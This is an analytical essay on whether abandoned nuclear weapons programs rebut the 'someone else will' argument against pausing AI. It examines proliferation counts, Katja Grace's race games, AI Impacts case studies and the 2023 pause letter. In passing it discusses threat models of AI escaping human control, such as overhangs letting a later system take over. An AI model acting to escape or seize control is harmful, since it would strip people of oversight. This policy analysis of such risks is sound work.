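# Abandoned nuclear weapons programs as an argument in the debate over pausing or slowing AI

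## The "someone else will" argument and the nuclear record used against it

Some researchers, campaigners and company heads want to slow AI development or stop it for a while because they fear that developers will build systems nobody can control. Their proposals range from a pause, or a halt to training AI systems above some level of capability, to a slowdown, or any measure that makes AI progress slower than it would otherwise be. The standard reply, known here as the "someone else will" argument, is that holding back is pointless or even harmful because another and perhaps less careful developer will build the technology anyway. People who favour a pause often answer that governments have several times delayed or given up technologies that they could have built and that seemed to offer them an advantage. The example of such technological restraint with the highest stakes is the atomic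 bomb. About thirty states have at least looked into making one, and nine have nuclear weapons today.

### Futility and rivalry

People use the "someone else will" argument to make two different claims. The first is that restraint changes nothing, because the technology is coming whatever any single developer does. The second is that restraint changes who gets there first, and that the winner will be worse than the developer who held back. These claims are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that a pause would not affect the outcome and the second implies that it would make the outcome much worse.

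Both claims appear in the US Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024, which Leach (2026) analysed in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, testified that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he did not think the pause experts were asking for would happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush. But Dally also urged the senators to preserve the American lead. Leach points out that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also, in the same hearings, as fragile enough that strict rules would stall it. If American rules can stall American AI, restraint has an effect, and the speaker has switched from arguing that restraint is futile to arguing that it would help rivals.

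In 2026 the rivalry claim is mostly about China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace how the idea of a race took hold in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks), modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. President Trump has since declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues answer that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that a race would be dangerous because the United States could lose it, it could set off a war, or humans could lose control of what they build. They accept that others might go ahead but deny that getting there first would be safe, an argument that does not depend on nuclear history.

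*The Future of Humanity*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), contains a careful statement of the futility argument. His Technological Completion Conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He reasons that general progress in instruments and understanding keeps making neglected routes easier, until even a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach with any amount of work, or people might be able to develop something and never do so, even while other research continues.

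The conjecture is about the very long run and gives no dates. Bostrom allows that funding decisions can bring one capability forward and delay another, that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and that having a capability does not mean using it. Only a permanent ban would require the conjecture to be false, so a person can accept the conjecture and still want a slowdown. Anders Sandberg more or less does this in *Differential Technology Development*. Sandberg thinks that if the conjecture is even approximately true, somebody will eventually develop deadly technologies that are cheap and easy to hide, whatever the bans, and concludes that people should work on getting protective technologies built before the dangerous ones.

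Nuclear weapons do not refute the conjecture either, because the United States built a bomb in 1945 and humanity had the capability from then on. The nuclear record can test a different claim, that once a powerful technology exists, every other state able to copy it will do so.

### What forecasters expected and what happened

Many informed people believed that. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons program at the funder Longview Philanthropy, collected this and other forecasts in the magazine Asterisk. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s.

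The Pentagon study behind Kennedy's warning was more sober. It named eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Knox and Squassoni (2021) note that this would have made twelve nuclear powers in all, and that the Pentagon considered that cost, law or moral pressure might deter some states. Four of the eight eventually built bombs, though only China and Israel had done so by 1973. Since ten states have ever built one, Kennedy's forecast was wildly wrong but the Pentagon's was closer, and anyone who cites the forecasts of the 1960s as failures ought to say which one they mean. After India tested a device in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to follow. Robichaud writes that only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have done so since.

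Governments read these failed forecasts, which complicates using them as evidence. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, an article in *International Security*, describes the old belief that civilian reactors would spread the bomb as at least partly a self-defeating prophecy. Officials who held it adopted policies that made hidden weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more costly for the state concerned. The pessimists may have been right about what would have happened if nobody had acted.

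### How many programs, and how many ended

Philipp Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons program. Of these, 17 launched one and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver. MIT News reports similar totals from Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*: 29 countries made some kind of effort, 19 tried to develop bombs and 10 succeeded. The appendix to Monteiro and Debs's *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) lists 31 programs in 27 countries. Ten of those programs produced a bomb, 19 ended without one, and two, in Iran and Syria, were still open when the list was published.

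| Count | Countries that at least explored | Countries that launched a program or tried for a bomb | Countries that got one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleek | 31 | 17 | 10 |
| Narang, in MIT News | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| Monteiro and Debs | 27 | no separate figure | 10 |

Sources agree on the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons but disagree on what counts as a program, mainly because they draw the line between thinking about a bomb and working on one in different places. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which builds on Bleek's data, classes a country as "considering" nuclear weapons if its leaders explore the option, or work to increase their capabilities, without launching a dedicated program. A country is "pursuing" them if it has an active program to acquire them or to be able to build them on short notice. Even with definitions this explicit, counts can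 differ slightly. Harvard's Belfer Center announced Bleek's paper with a count of seventeen programs launched, while the James Martin Center's notice of the same paper put the count at sixteen.

The totals also depend on what each source counts as a case. Monteiro and Debs count Taiwan, Australia, Yugoslavia and Iran twice each, because each started, stopped and started again. They include Argentina while arguing that it was not really seeking a bomb, and leave out Indonesia, which announced in the mid-1960s that it would get nuclear weapons but does not seem to have considered investing in the technology. They also omit Germany's wartime program. Our World in Data does not count Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan as having possessed nuclear weapons, since they never had operational control of the Soviet warheads left on their soil.

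The choice of line changes the answer. Of the countries that at least explored the bomb, about a third got it (10 of Bleek's 31). Of the countries that launched a dedicated program, more than half did (10 of Bleek's 17, or 10 of Narang's 19). "Most states that started or considered a nuclear weapons program gave it up" is true. Without the words "or considered", only about half gave it up, even counting South Africa, which built bombs and then gave them up, as having quit.

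### Why states stopped

Sweden worked towards a bomb from 1954 to 1969. Its airspace lay on the flight path of both superpowers' bombers, and it saw the Soviet Union as the threat. But the bomb divided the governing Social Democrats and competed for money with the aircraft and ships that the armed forces also wanted. Although officially neutral, Sweden was also quietly preparing to receive Western help if war came, so Monteiro and Debs count the United States as its informal ally. Narang classifies Sweden as a "hedger", a state that had the potential to build the bomb but held off.

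Taiwan had stronger reasons to want a bomb but less freedom to decide whether to build one. After China tested a bomb in 1964, Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, was alarmed enough to ask President Johnson to attack the Chinese program. Johnson did not, and Taiwan started its own. Over the next decade Taiwan's position got worse: the United Nations expelled it, President Nixon opened relations with Beijing, and in 1974 the United States agreed to withdraw the nuclear weapons it had stationed on the island. Taiwan gave up its program in 1977, while China was still a threat, because the United States was its protector and had enough leverage to insist. It tried again in 1987, after the United States had cancelled the two countries' defence treaty, and stopped the following year.

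South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up, and it did so when its reasons for having them were disappearing. Its white minority government feared the Soviet-backed movement that had taken power in Angola with the help of Cuban troops. The government had nuclear weapons by 1979 and eventually built six warheads. It then dismantled them and revealed this in 1993. By the time it gave them up, the Cold War was ending, Cuban soldiers were leaving Angola, and the government was preparing to negotiate its own way out of power.

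Scholars who compare all the cases find several causes and weigh them differently. Robichaud lists security guarantees from the superpowers, controls on nuclear exports, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm that respectable states do not acquire the bomb. Knox and Squassoni report that most observers consider the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, pivotal. Ariel Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, gives the United States the main credit because it created a political climate that discouraged would-be nuclear states. Sandberg likewise thinks non-proliferation has depended more on political pressure than on law, and that it has been easier because bomb fuel is hard to make and its supply can be restricted.

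The dates suggest that more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty led states to abandon their programs. Five of the nineteen programs that Monteiro and Debs list as ending without a bomb were over before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, including West Germany's, Italy's and Egypt's. Several states with active programs, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, at first refused to sign. The exact mix of causes is still uncertain. Mattiacci and Jones, who built a statistical model of why states reverse course, describe the earlier evidence as largely piecemeal. By Robichaud's estimate, about two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge, so many of them gave up only the final steps towards one.

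### From the record to an argument about AI

Much of this history reached the AI debate through Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance whose catalogue of restrained technologies later writers draw on. *Paths Untaken* (Maas 2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, lists the nuclear programs with radiological weapons, weather control, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and many more. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because a technology nobody built leaves little trace and looks in hindsight as if it would never have worked. He adds a caveat that should accompany the examples when others cite them. Single states held back more easily when a technology's development was long and uncertain and produced nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. Maas writes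 that these features seem absent or weaker in AI, which also lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible.

Maas writes that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs "undertaken or considered". The lower figure matches Bleek's count of 31 countries that at least explored the bomb. None of the three counts above reaches 38, which would require looser criteria. The essay's opening claim that dozens of programs were voluntarily cancelled is harder to defend. Monteiro and Debs count nineteen that ended without a bomb, and "voluntarily" describes Sweden's case much better than Taiwan's or Iraq's. UN inspectors destroyed Iraq's program after the 1991 Gulf War.

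How much these corrections matter depends on how a writer uses the record. One use is as an existence proof, an example showing that something can happen but not how often. The claim that nobody ever resists is false if even one state could have built the bomb and did not, so for this use it doesn't matter whether the total is 17 or 38. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and found that the comparison works well for making ambitious proposals discussable, even though the technologies differ. An existence proof can help with that, but it can't show whether a particular pause is likely to hold.

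The more ambitious use is a base-rate argument, which estimates how likely developers are to give up some kind of AI from how often states gave up the bomb. That rate is about two-thirds if states that only considered a weapon are counted, and under a half if they are not. Maas's wider catalogue cannot supply a rate, because it lists technologies that people held back but not the ones they considered and went on to build. Even a high rate would not settle the rivalry claim, which needs only one developer to go ahead. Suppose ten developers could build some dangerous system, and each independently had a two-in-three chance of holding back, roughly the share of exploring states that never got a bomb. The chance that all ten hold back is (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or less than 2 percent.

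American guarantees and threats influenced many states at once, so nineteen abandoned programs are weaker evidence than nineteen independent decisions would be. For the same reason, the 2 percent figure is too pessimistic if someone can put similar pressure on every developer who matters.

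## Katja Grace's 2022 essay on slowing down AI

Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022. She was a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how advanced AI might affect the world, and she wrote the essay for people who already believed that AI might kill everyone. In her experience, they had spent about fifteen years on the technical problem of making superhuman AI safe and had dismissed slowing AI down with almost no discussion. Grace guessed that some attempt to slow AI would be a good idea, but she said she could go either way and did not insist on any particular measure. She asked her readers to approach the political obstacles with the same enthusiasm they brought to technical ones, however hard those looked.

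Grace starts from three objections that she attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander. The first is that efforts to slow AI would mostly affect American developers and the most careful companies, so somebody more reckless would get there first. The second is that coordinating the whole world to prevent this looks nearly hopeless, since some countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to. The third is that campaigning against AI companies would antagonise researchers who are friends of the safety community and whose goodwill helps keep safety on the agenda. Grace answers the third objection briefly, arguing that many AI researchers also think the technology could be catastrophic, so asking for caution is a way of cooperating with them. She spends much more of the essay on the other two.

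Grace uses "slowing down" broadly, to include cutting AI funding in general, moving researchers to safer work, and halting some kinds of system until people are confident that they are safe. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, objected in the comments on peterhartree's 2022 link to the essay that Grace had lumped together very different measures, many of them already under way. He would keep the term for slowing improvement in the world's peak or average AI capabilities, whether or not anyone deploys them. The distinction also matters for historical comparisons, because a long vaccine trial is a precedent for careful deployment but not a close one for leaving a capability undeveloped.

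### Nuclear weapons as one item in a list

Grace argues that the world barely pursues any of the technologies it could. She is replying to the common view that technology is a path the world has to follow, which she connects in a footnote to Bostrom's conjecture. To show that her claim holds even for valuable technologies, she lists ten kinds where she guesses that worries about safety or ethics have made research or use much slower than it could be. They include nuclear power, fracking, human cloning, geoengineering and new recreational drugs. In another of her examples, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

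The fifth entry covers nuclear, biological and "maybe chemical" weapons, and ends with the doubt "(or maybe these just aren't useful)". Grace does not count abandoned nuclear programs or name a country that had one. She credits Maas's catalogue and the language model GPT-3 as inspirations for the list.

The doubt in that parenthesis is serious, because a government that drops a bomb program it would gain nothing from has not shown restraint. The doubt applies more to South Africa, which no longer had much use for its warheads, than to Taiwan, which still faced China. But Taiwan stopped under American pressure, and Grace's list is supposed to contain technologies that people held back out of concern for safety or ethics. Few abandoned programs clearly meet both of her conditions. Sweden's perhaps comes closest, though money also played a part in its decision.

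Elsewhere in the essay, Grace's argument relies on some technologies being useless. She points out that nobody builds machines that spread caviar on roads, and argues that an AI system likely to destroy its builder would be at least as useless. On this reading, a state that gave up the bomb because it saw no benefit is an example of people sensibly rejecting something not worth building. AI developers would have to recognise that such a system is not worth building, and Grace admits that they may be committed to a mistake, or may expect the gains to arrive well before the harms.

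She mentions nuclear weapons twice more. In an aside, she gives non-proliferation as an example of the "impressive things" the world has coordinated on. And when she suggests that AI researchers could publish less, she cites the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues, who arranged around 1940 for scientists to withhold nuclear papers that might help Germany. They sometimes sent a paper to a journal to establish their priority and asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely. These scientists did slow a dangerous technology, but they did it to hold back a rival, and their own side went on to build the bomb. Without these references, Grace's list would still have nine entries and her main argument about rivals would be unchanged.

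The list is also a weak argument for slowing AI because in several of the cases caution probably did more harm than good. Grace calls some of it "probably-excessive". Her essay was influential on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) lists it among the twenty posts with the most votes, out of 339 nominated. One reviewer there called it among the most important posts of the year and tentatively credited it with a large shift towards trying to slow AI down. But the reviewer also thought that technological progress had driven most of humanity's success, which should create a strong presumption against stopping almost any technology. In the reviewer's view, many of the arguments then gaining ground against AI, such as those about jobs or copyright, would count equally against a great deal of progress that nobody should want to stop.

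### Three games

Grace's main answer to the rivalry claim uses game theory rather than history. She asks what game the developers are actually playing and compares three simple games in which two players each decide whether to build.

In the arms race, a player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. The lone builder therefore gains 9 units overall, and the other player loses 10. If both build, each loses 1. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does, but both players do better if neither builds than if both do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

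In what Grace calls the suicide race, everything is destroyed if either player builds. Both players lose their 10 units, and any player who built loses 1 more. Neither has a reason to build, even if the other might.

She then combines the two in a "safety-or-suicide race". If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of disaster, and if the players survive, they are back in the arms race. The table gives the average payoffs, with player A's first.

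| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not build** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A player who builds alone has an even chance of winning 10 or losing 10, and loses another 1 for building, so the expected payoff is −1. A player who holds back while the other builds loses 10 either way. The best policy is now to copy the other player. If the other holds back, holding back gives 0 and building gives −1. If the other builds, building gives −6 and holding back gives −10.

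Grace says that very low odds of disaster would turn this game back into the arms race and very high odds would turn it into the suicide race. She does not calculate the thresholds, but they follow from her payoffs. With a chance of disaster *p*, a lone builder gets 9 if things go well and −11 if they don't, an average of 9 − 20*p*. That is better than the 0 from holding back only if *p* is below 0.45. Against a rival who builds, holding back yields −10 and building yields an average of −1 − 10*p*, so building is better if *p* is below 0.9. A player should therefore always build when the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, do what the other does between 45 and 90 percent, and never build above 90 percent.

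Taken literally, those thresholds weaken Grace's case. She cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent, and says that about half the respondents were more pessimistic than she was. Those odds fall well within the range that the thresholds classify as an arms race. She could reply that she made the payoffs up, as she says, and that human extinction is more than ten times worse than the cost of some research.

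If each player loses 1,000 units from extinction instead of 10, the lower threshold drops from 45 percent to just under 1 percent. At the odds the researchers gave, neither player then gains by building if the other holds back. But the upper threshold stays at 90 percent, because in this game a player whose rival is certain to build faces the same chance of extinction either way, and building avoids a loss of 10 units if everyone survives. A larger loss from extinction therefore strengthens the case for a mutual pause, but it gives a player no reason to pause alone if its rival is certain to build.

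A player who is unsure whether the rival will build has to estimate how likely that is. With the payoffs in Grace's table, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival builds is below 20 percent. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 units and the chance of disaster is 10 percent, holding back is better unless the chance that the rival builds is above 92 percent. The nuclear record could have helped Grace with this estimate, because it is evidence about how often states that could build a dangerous weapon went ahead, but she never connects the two.

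The 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher who credits Grace, extends her games into a general rule. The chance of disaster at which a mutual pause becomes stable depends only on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. If the two are equally large, the chance has to be at least 50 percent, but if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10 percent is enough. The post answers Hunter Ash, who had argued that AI is nothing like nuclear weapons because a state can build a bomb without firing it, whereas building a dangerous AI system and "firing" it are the same act. The post replies that if the odds of disaster are high enough, the AI race has the same structure as nuclear deterrence, in which each side prefers to refrain if it is confident that the other will. The hard part of an agreement would then be verifying that the other side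 was keeping to it.

Grace also mentions a nuclear case that resembles her suicide race more closely than any abandoned program does. Some people working on the first atomic bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated that the chance was small and continued their work.

People disagree about how bad disaster would be compared with winning. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that a leader might value winning enormously, since getting advanced AI soon could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. People also disagree about which game describes the race. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which a state does better by cooperating if it can rely on the other side. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*,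 instead starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and finds that the two sides end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

People who call AI an arms race can point to the companies visibly racing, but Grace has repeatedly argued that this doesn't show racing is in anyone's interest. In a 2023 article for TIME, she described people on thin ice, one of whom considers sprinting because Bob might sprint less carefully. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. This is a fair point against citing the race as a reason to race. It is less help to a developer deciding how to respond to a competitor who is mistaken and racing anyway. Grace conceded in 2022 that holding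 back in the mere hope of a better outcome may not make sense against such an opponent, and she recommended talking to them.

### When a rival goes ahead anyway

In another of Grace's models of that situation, each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and part of one player's safety work also benefits the other. In her example, AI without adequate safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the opponent is investing everything in speed. A player who invests fully in safety has no chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work carries over to the opponent. Grace finds that investing fully in safety is still the best choice, because making the likely winner safer does more good than having a chance of winning without much safety.

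The result depends heavily on whether the opponent uses the research. Grace raises this objection herself in an imagined conversation with a friend and says the models "probably aren't very good". She claims only that it is far from obvious whether a player in this position should speed up or slow down.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had two other reasons to doubt that a slowdown would help, even if it were feasible. The first is what researchers call an overhang. If developers hold back while chips and algorithms keep improving, a dangerous system built later will have more to work with and will be able to take over more easily. The second is that restrictions may fall hardest on careful companies. Limits on computing power might apply to firms that have safety teams and openly say they are building artificial general intelligence, but miss firms that do similar work and describe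 it as making powerful tools.

States that hedge are a rough nuclear counterpart to overhangs, because they have stopped but could finish a bomb much faster than a state starting from nothing. Grace discusses the related idea that if AI can be slowed only by a limited amount, it might be better to slow it later, when research on more advanced systems would be more useful. She finds this plausible but thinks it could also plausibly be wrong.

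### Coordination without a treaty

Alexander's other objection was that coordinating the whole world is too hard. Grace thinks people who say this are picturing a treaty that every country signs and is tempted to break. She argues that people can end up doing the same thing without such a treaty, either because they have the same reasons or because they copy each other and punish those who don't conform. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everyone can see that it is a bad idea. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who think those clothes look better, because it would now be strange.

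Grace argues that if dangerous AI is bad for whoever builds it, spreading good information about it could do much to slow its development. Governments might also pass similar rules separately, since every government has reason to fear losing power to machines it can't control. Her most relevant example is the genetic modification of humans. It could make a country more competitive, but as far as she knows, countries barely pursue it, even though they haven't explicitly coordinated to avoid it. China imprisoned a scientist who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became babies.

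Some states dropped their nuclear weapons programs before there was a Non-Proliferation Treaty to sign, which offers some support for the idea that restraint does not require a formal agreement, although Grace does not use this evidence. But American pressure influenced many of the states that stopped, and that is more deliberate than her example of people not eating sand because they don't want to.

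Sand is also an easy case because eating it has no appeal at any stage. As one reader of the essay objected, an AI system 1 percent better than the last one usually brings a benefit and kills nobody, and no one knows which step will be dangerous. If ninety-nine laboratories stop at some point and one disagrees, that one can still take the next step. Good information might persuade everyone that some step is too dangerous without getting them to agree on which one.

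Grace (2026) is blunter in *An easy coordination problem?*. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run companies building advanced AI, and all have said that it could be extremely dangerous. She asks what would stop these four from agreeing to pause if they wanted to, and whether they have really tried to persuade the leader of China. These are good questions for people who treat the race as inevitable, but they leave open what any of the four would accept as proof that the others had stopped.

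### The case studies at AI Impacts

Grace's list consisted largely of guesses, and her colleagues at AI Impacts set out to investigate similar cases. In the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, they look for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. Taiwan's abandoned bomb program would probably not meet this demanding definition.

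The project's catalogue, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, was last edited in October 2023. It then contained three investigated cases: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. Nuclear weapons appeared only among the "plausible cases" that AI Impacts had not investigated, in an entry that also covered chemical and biological weapons and land mines.

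| Case | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | International organizations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and research ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic |

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from cases that Jeffrey Heninger researched. Geoengineering might cost $1–10 billion a year, a thousandth of its estimated benefit, but climate scientists and campaigners have effectively prevented the research needed before it could be used. Italy banned nuclear power, and safety oversight made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Challenge trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available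 more than a month sooner, but researchers didn't run the first one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

Korzekwa attributes most of this restraint to social norms, especially those backed by enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would risk losing its standing in medicine altogether, which is much worse than a fine. Regulators are also cautious because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong and rarely thank them for approving something that goes well. Small groups of scientists can also have great influence, and a norm that has held for decades can give way quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

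Korzekwa also found that limiting the use of a technology can slow its development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition from about 1970 reduced the number of new plants and so the chance to learn from building them. Seo Sanghyeon had suggested in an exchange with Brundage, another commenter, that restricting the deployment of AI would also slow progress, by reducing funding. Brundage answered that the most powerful AI systems had not depended much on revenue from deployment, because cheaper chips had come largely from other markets and companies such as Google were investing for the long term, but he added that this might be changing. Korzekwa was very uncertain whether the lesson from reactors would apply to AI.

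Korzekwa's main doubt about the case studies is whether anybody was strongly tempted. The total value at stake was enormous, but much of it would have gone to the public as better health or a cooler climate, and it is not clear that Pfizer, for example, would have earned much more by finishing its vaccine two months earlier. He says the real temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. He expects AI companies to capture the value of their product more easily than reactor builders could, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign that the companies expect this too. Grace had a similar doubt about weapons, but she questioned whether they were useful at all, rather than whether they were useful to the people who gave them up.

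Korzekwa also warns that the standard for success may be higher with AI. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so building half as many removes about half of the problem. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, he writes, norms and regulation that worked as well as they have for nuclear power would still be inadequate.

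## The 2023 pause letter and the precedents argued over

Three months after Grace's essay appeared, the argument about slowing AI reached the newspapers. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks. The pause did not happen. Companies went on to train much more powerful systems, and no government ordered them to stop.

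The Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, argued in the letter that society had already paused other potentially catastrophic technologies. In a footnote it gave four examples: human cloning, human germline modification (genetic changes that children inherit), gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. None involves nuclear weapons, although the president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* signed the letter. Eugenics is an odd choice, since governments practised it for decades before it fell into disgrace, and nobody paused it to make it safer.

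The Institute offered a closer precedent nine days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). In the 1970s, biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they worried about its safety. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, scientists and government experts agreed to prohibit certain experiments and wrote rules for the rest. The Institute credits this with helping biotechnology advance faster afterwards.

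Asilomar resembles the pause the signatories wanted, a short halt by the people doing the work, followed by rules. It is weaker evidence against the rivalry claim. A laboratory that waited for the rules risked losing a discovery to a competitor, but few people thought the first to splice genes would dominate the world.

The Institute gave two reasons, neither of them historical, why a pause would not let other countries overtake. It said that nobody "wins" by building an AI system that may be uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. The first reason describes Grace's suicide race, and it will persuade only people who already think the next systems could be that dangerous. The second is in some tension with the Institute's admission, in the same document, that the necessary coordination would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Either the pause ends before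 the rules are ready, or it continues and rivals have more time to catch up.

### "It will simply benefit China"

Critics of the letter mostly pointed to rivalry. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. At the time, he chaired an organisation devoted to American competitiveness in AI, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Says Industry Must Develop Guardrails for AI* (2023). But he also thought people might be understating the dangers of AI, worried about a "race to the bottom", and wanted the industry to agree on guardrails quickly.

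Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates found it hard to see how a pause could work globally, Reuters reported in *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'* (2023). A month later, he told ABC that pausing only the "good guys" would probably hurt them, according to Bove's *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research* (2023).

Schmidt and Gates objected to a pause that would leave someone out, but the signatories had asked for one that covered everyone who mattered. The objection is fair as a prediction of how the request would turn out, but it needs an argument for why China would refuse. In these reports, neither man gave one or mentioned the nuclear record. The Institute's claim that six months was too short was also quite plausible at the time. Prakash notes that the Chinese search company Baidu lost $3 billion in market value after the chatbot it launched in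 March disappointed investors.

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, compared the global rules that AI needs to the treaties that have restrained the spread of nuclear weapons, Bove reports, but thought rivals could develop AI in secret much more easily than nuclear weapons. He had not signed the letter because he thought people in China would not stop if Americans did, and that it is "very hard to verify" whether anyone has stopped.

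Hinton's objection is better than Schmidt's because Hinton explains why a method that worked for bombs might fail for AI. But he may have overestimated how visible bomb programs are. South Africa built six warheads and did not acknowledge them until 1993.

### Who brought in the bomb

Sigal Samuel had taken up the "someone else will" argument in Vox the same month, in *The case for slowing down AI*. She reports hearing it often from technologists in Silicon Valley and calls the inevitability of technological progress a myth. Her counterexamples are biological ones from Grace's essay, such as human cloning. She adds that they may not carry over to AI, because medicine has ethics boards and a tradition of doing no harm, while the technology industry has celebrated moving fast and breaking things.

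Samuel's article uses nuclear weapons mainly as a contrast with AI. She writes that nobody can uninvent the bomb, but people can still decide not to build catastrophic AI because it doesn't exist yet. She also thinks AI is less like the bomb than like electricity, which has so many uses that it makes little sense to ask who gets it first. She doesn't mention any abandoned nuclear program, and comes closest when she remarks that countries have managed non-proliferation far better than many people feared in the early atomic age.

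Samuel's longest nuclear example is Leo Szilard. Grace had also cited his efforts to keep nuclear research from Germany, and Samuel adds that he patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and asked the British War Office to keep the patent secret. Later, fearing that Germany would build a bomb anyway, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American program. Szilard had organised the restraint but abandoned it because of the "someone else will" argument, though Germany never built a bomb.

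Opponents of slowing AI also cited the Cold War. A senior Microsoft executive told Samuel that the United States should view competition with China much as it had viewed competition with Russia. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during that competition, so the comparison doesn't show that rivals can't agree on limits.

PauseAI, a group that organises protests for a pause, relies more directly on treaties. In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, it lists eight international agreements and bodies as precedents, including the protocol that ended production of ozone-destroying chemicals, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, the NPT and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The group credits the NPT and related agreements with dissuading many countries from pursuing nuclear weapons. This is closer to citing the abandoned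 programs than anything in the Institute's letter or FAQ, but PauseAI names none of them and gives treaties more credit than the dates justify.

A list of successful treaties is also weak evidence of how often treaties succeed, and one of the successes PauseAI lists is doubtful. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons program for years, the kind of cheating that worried Hinton.

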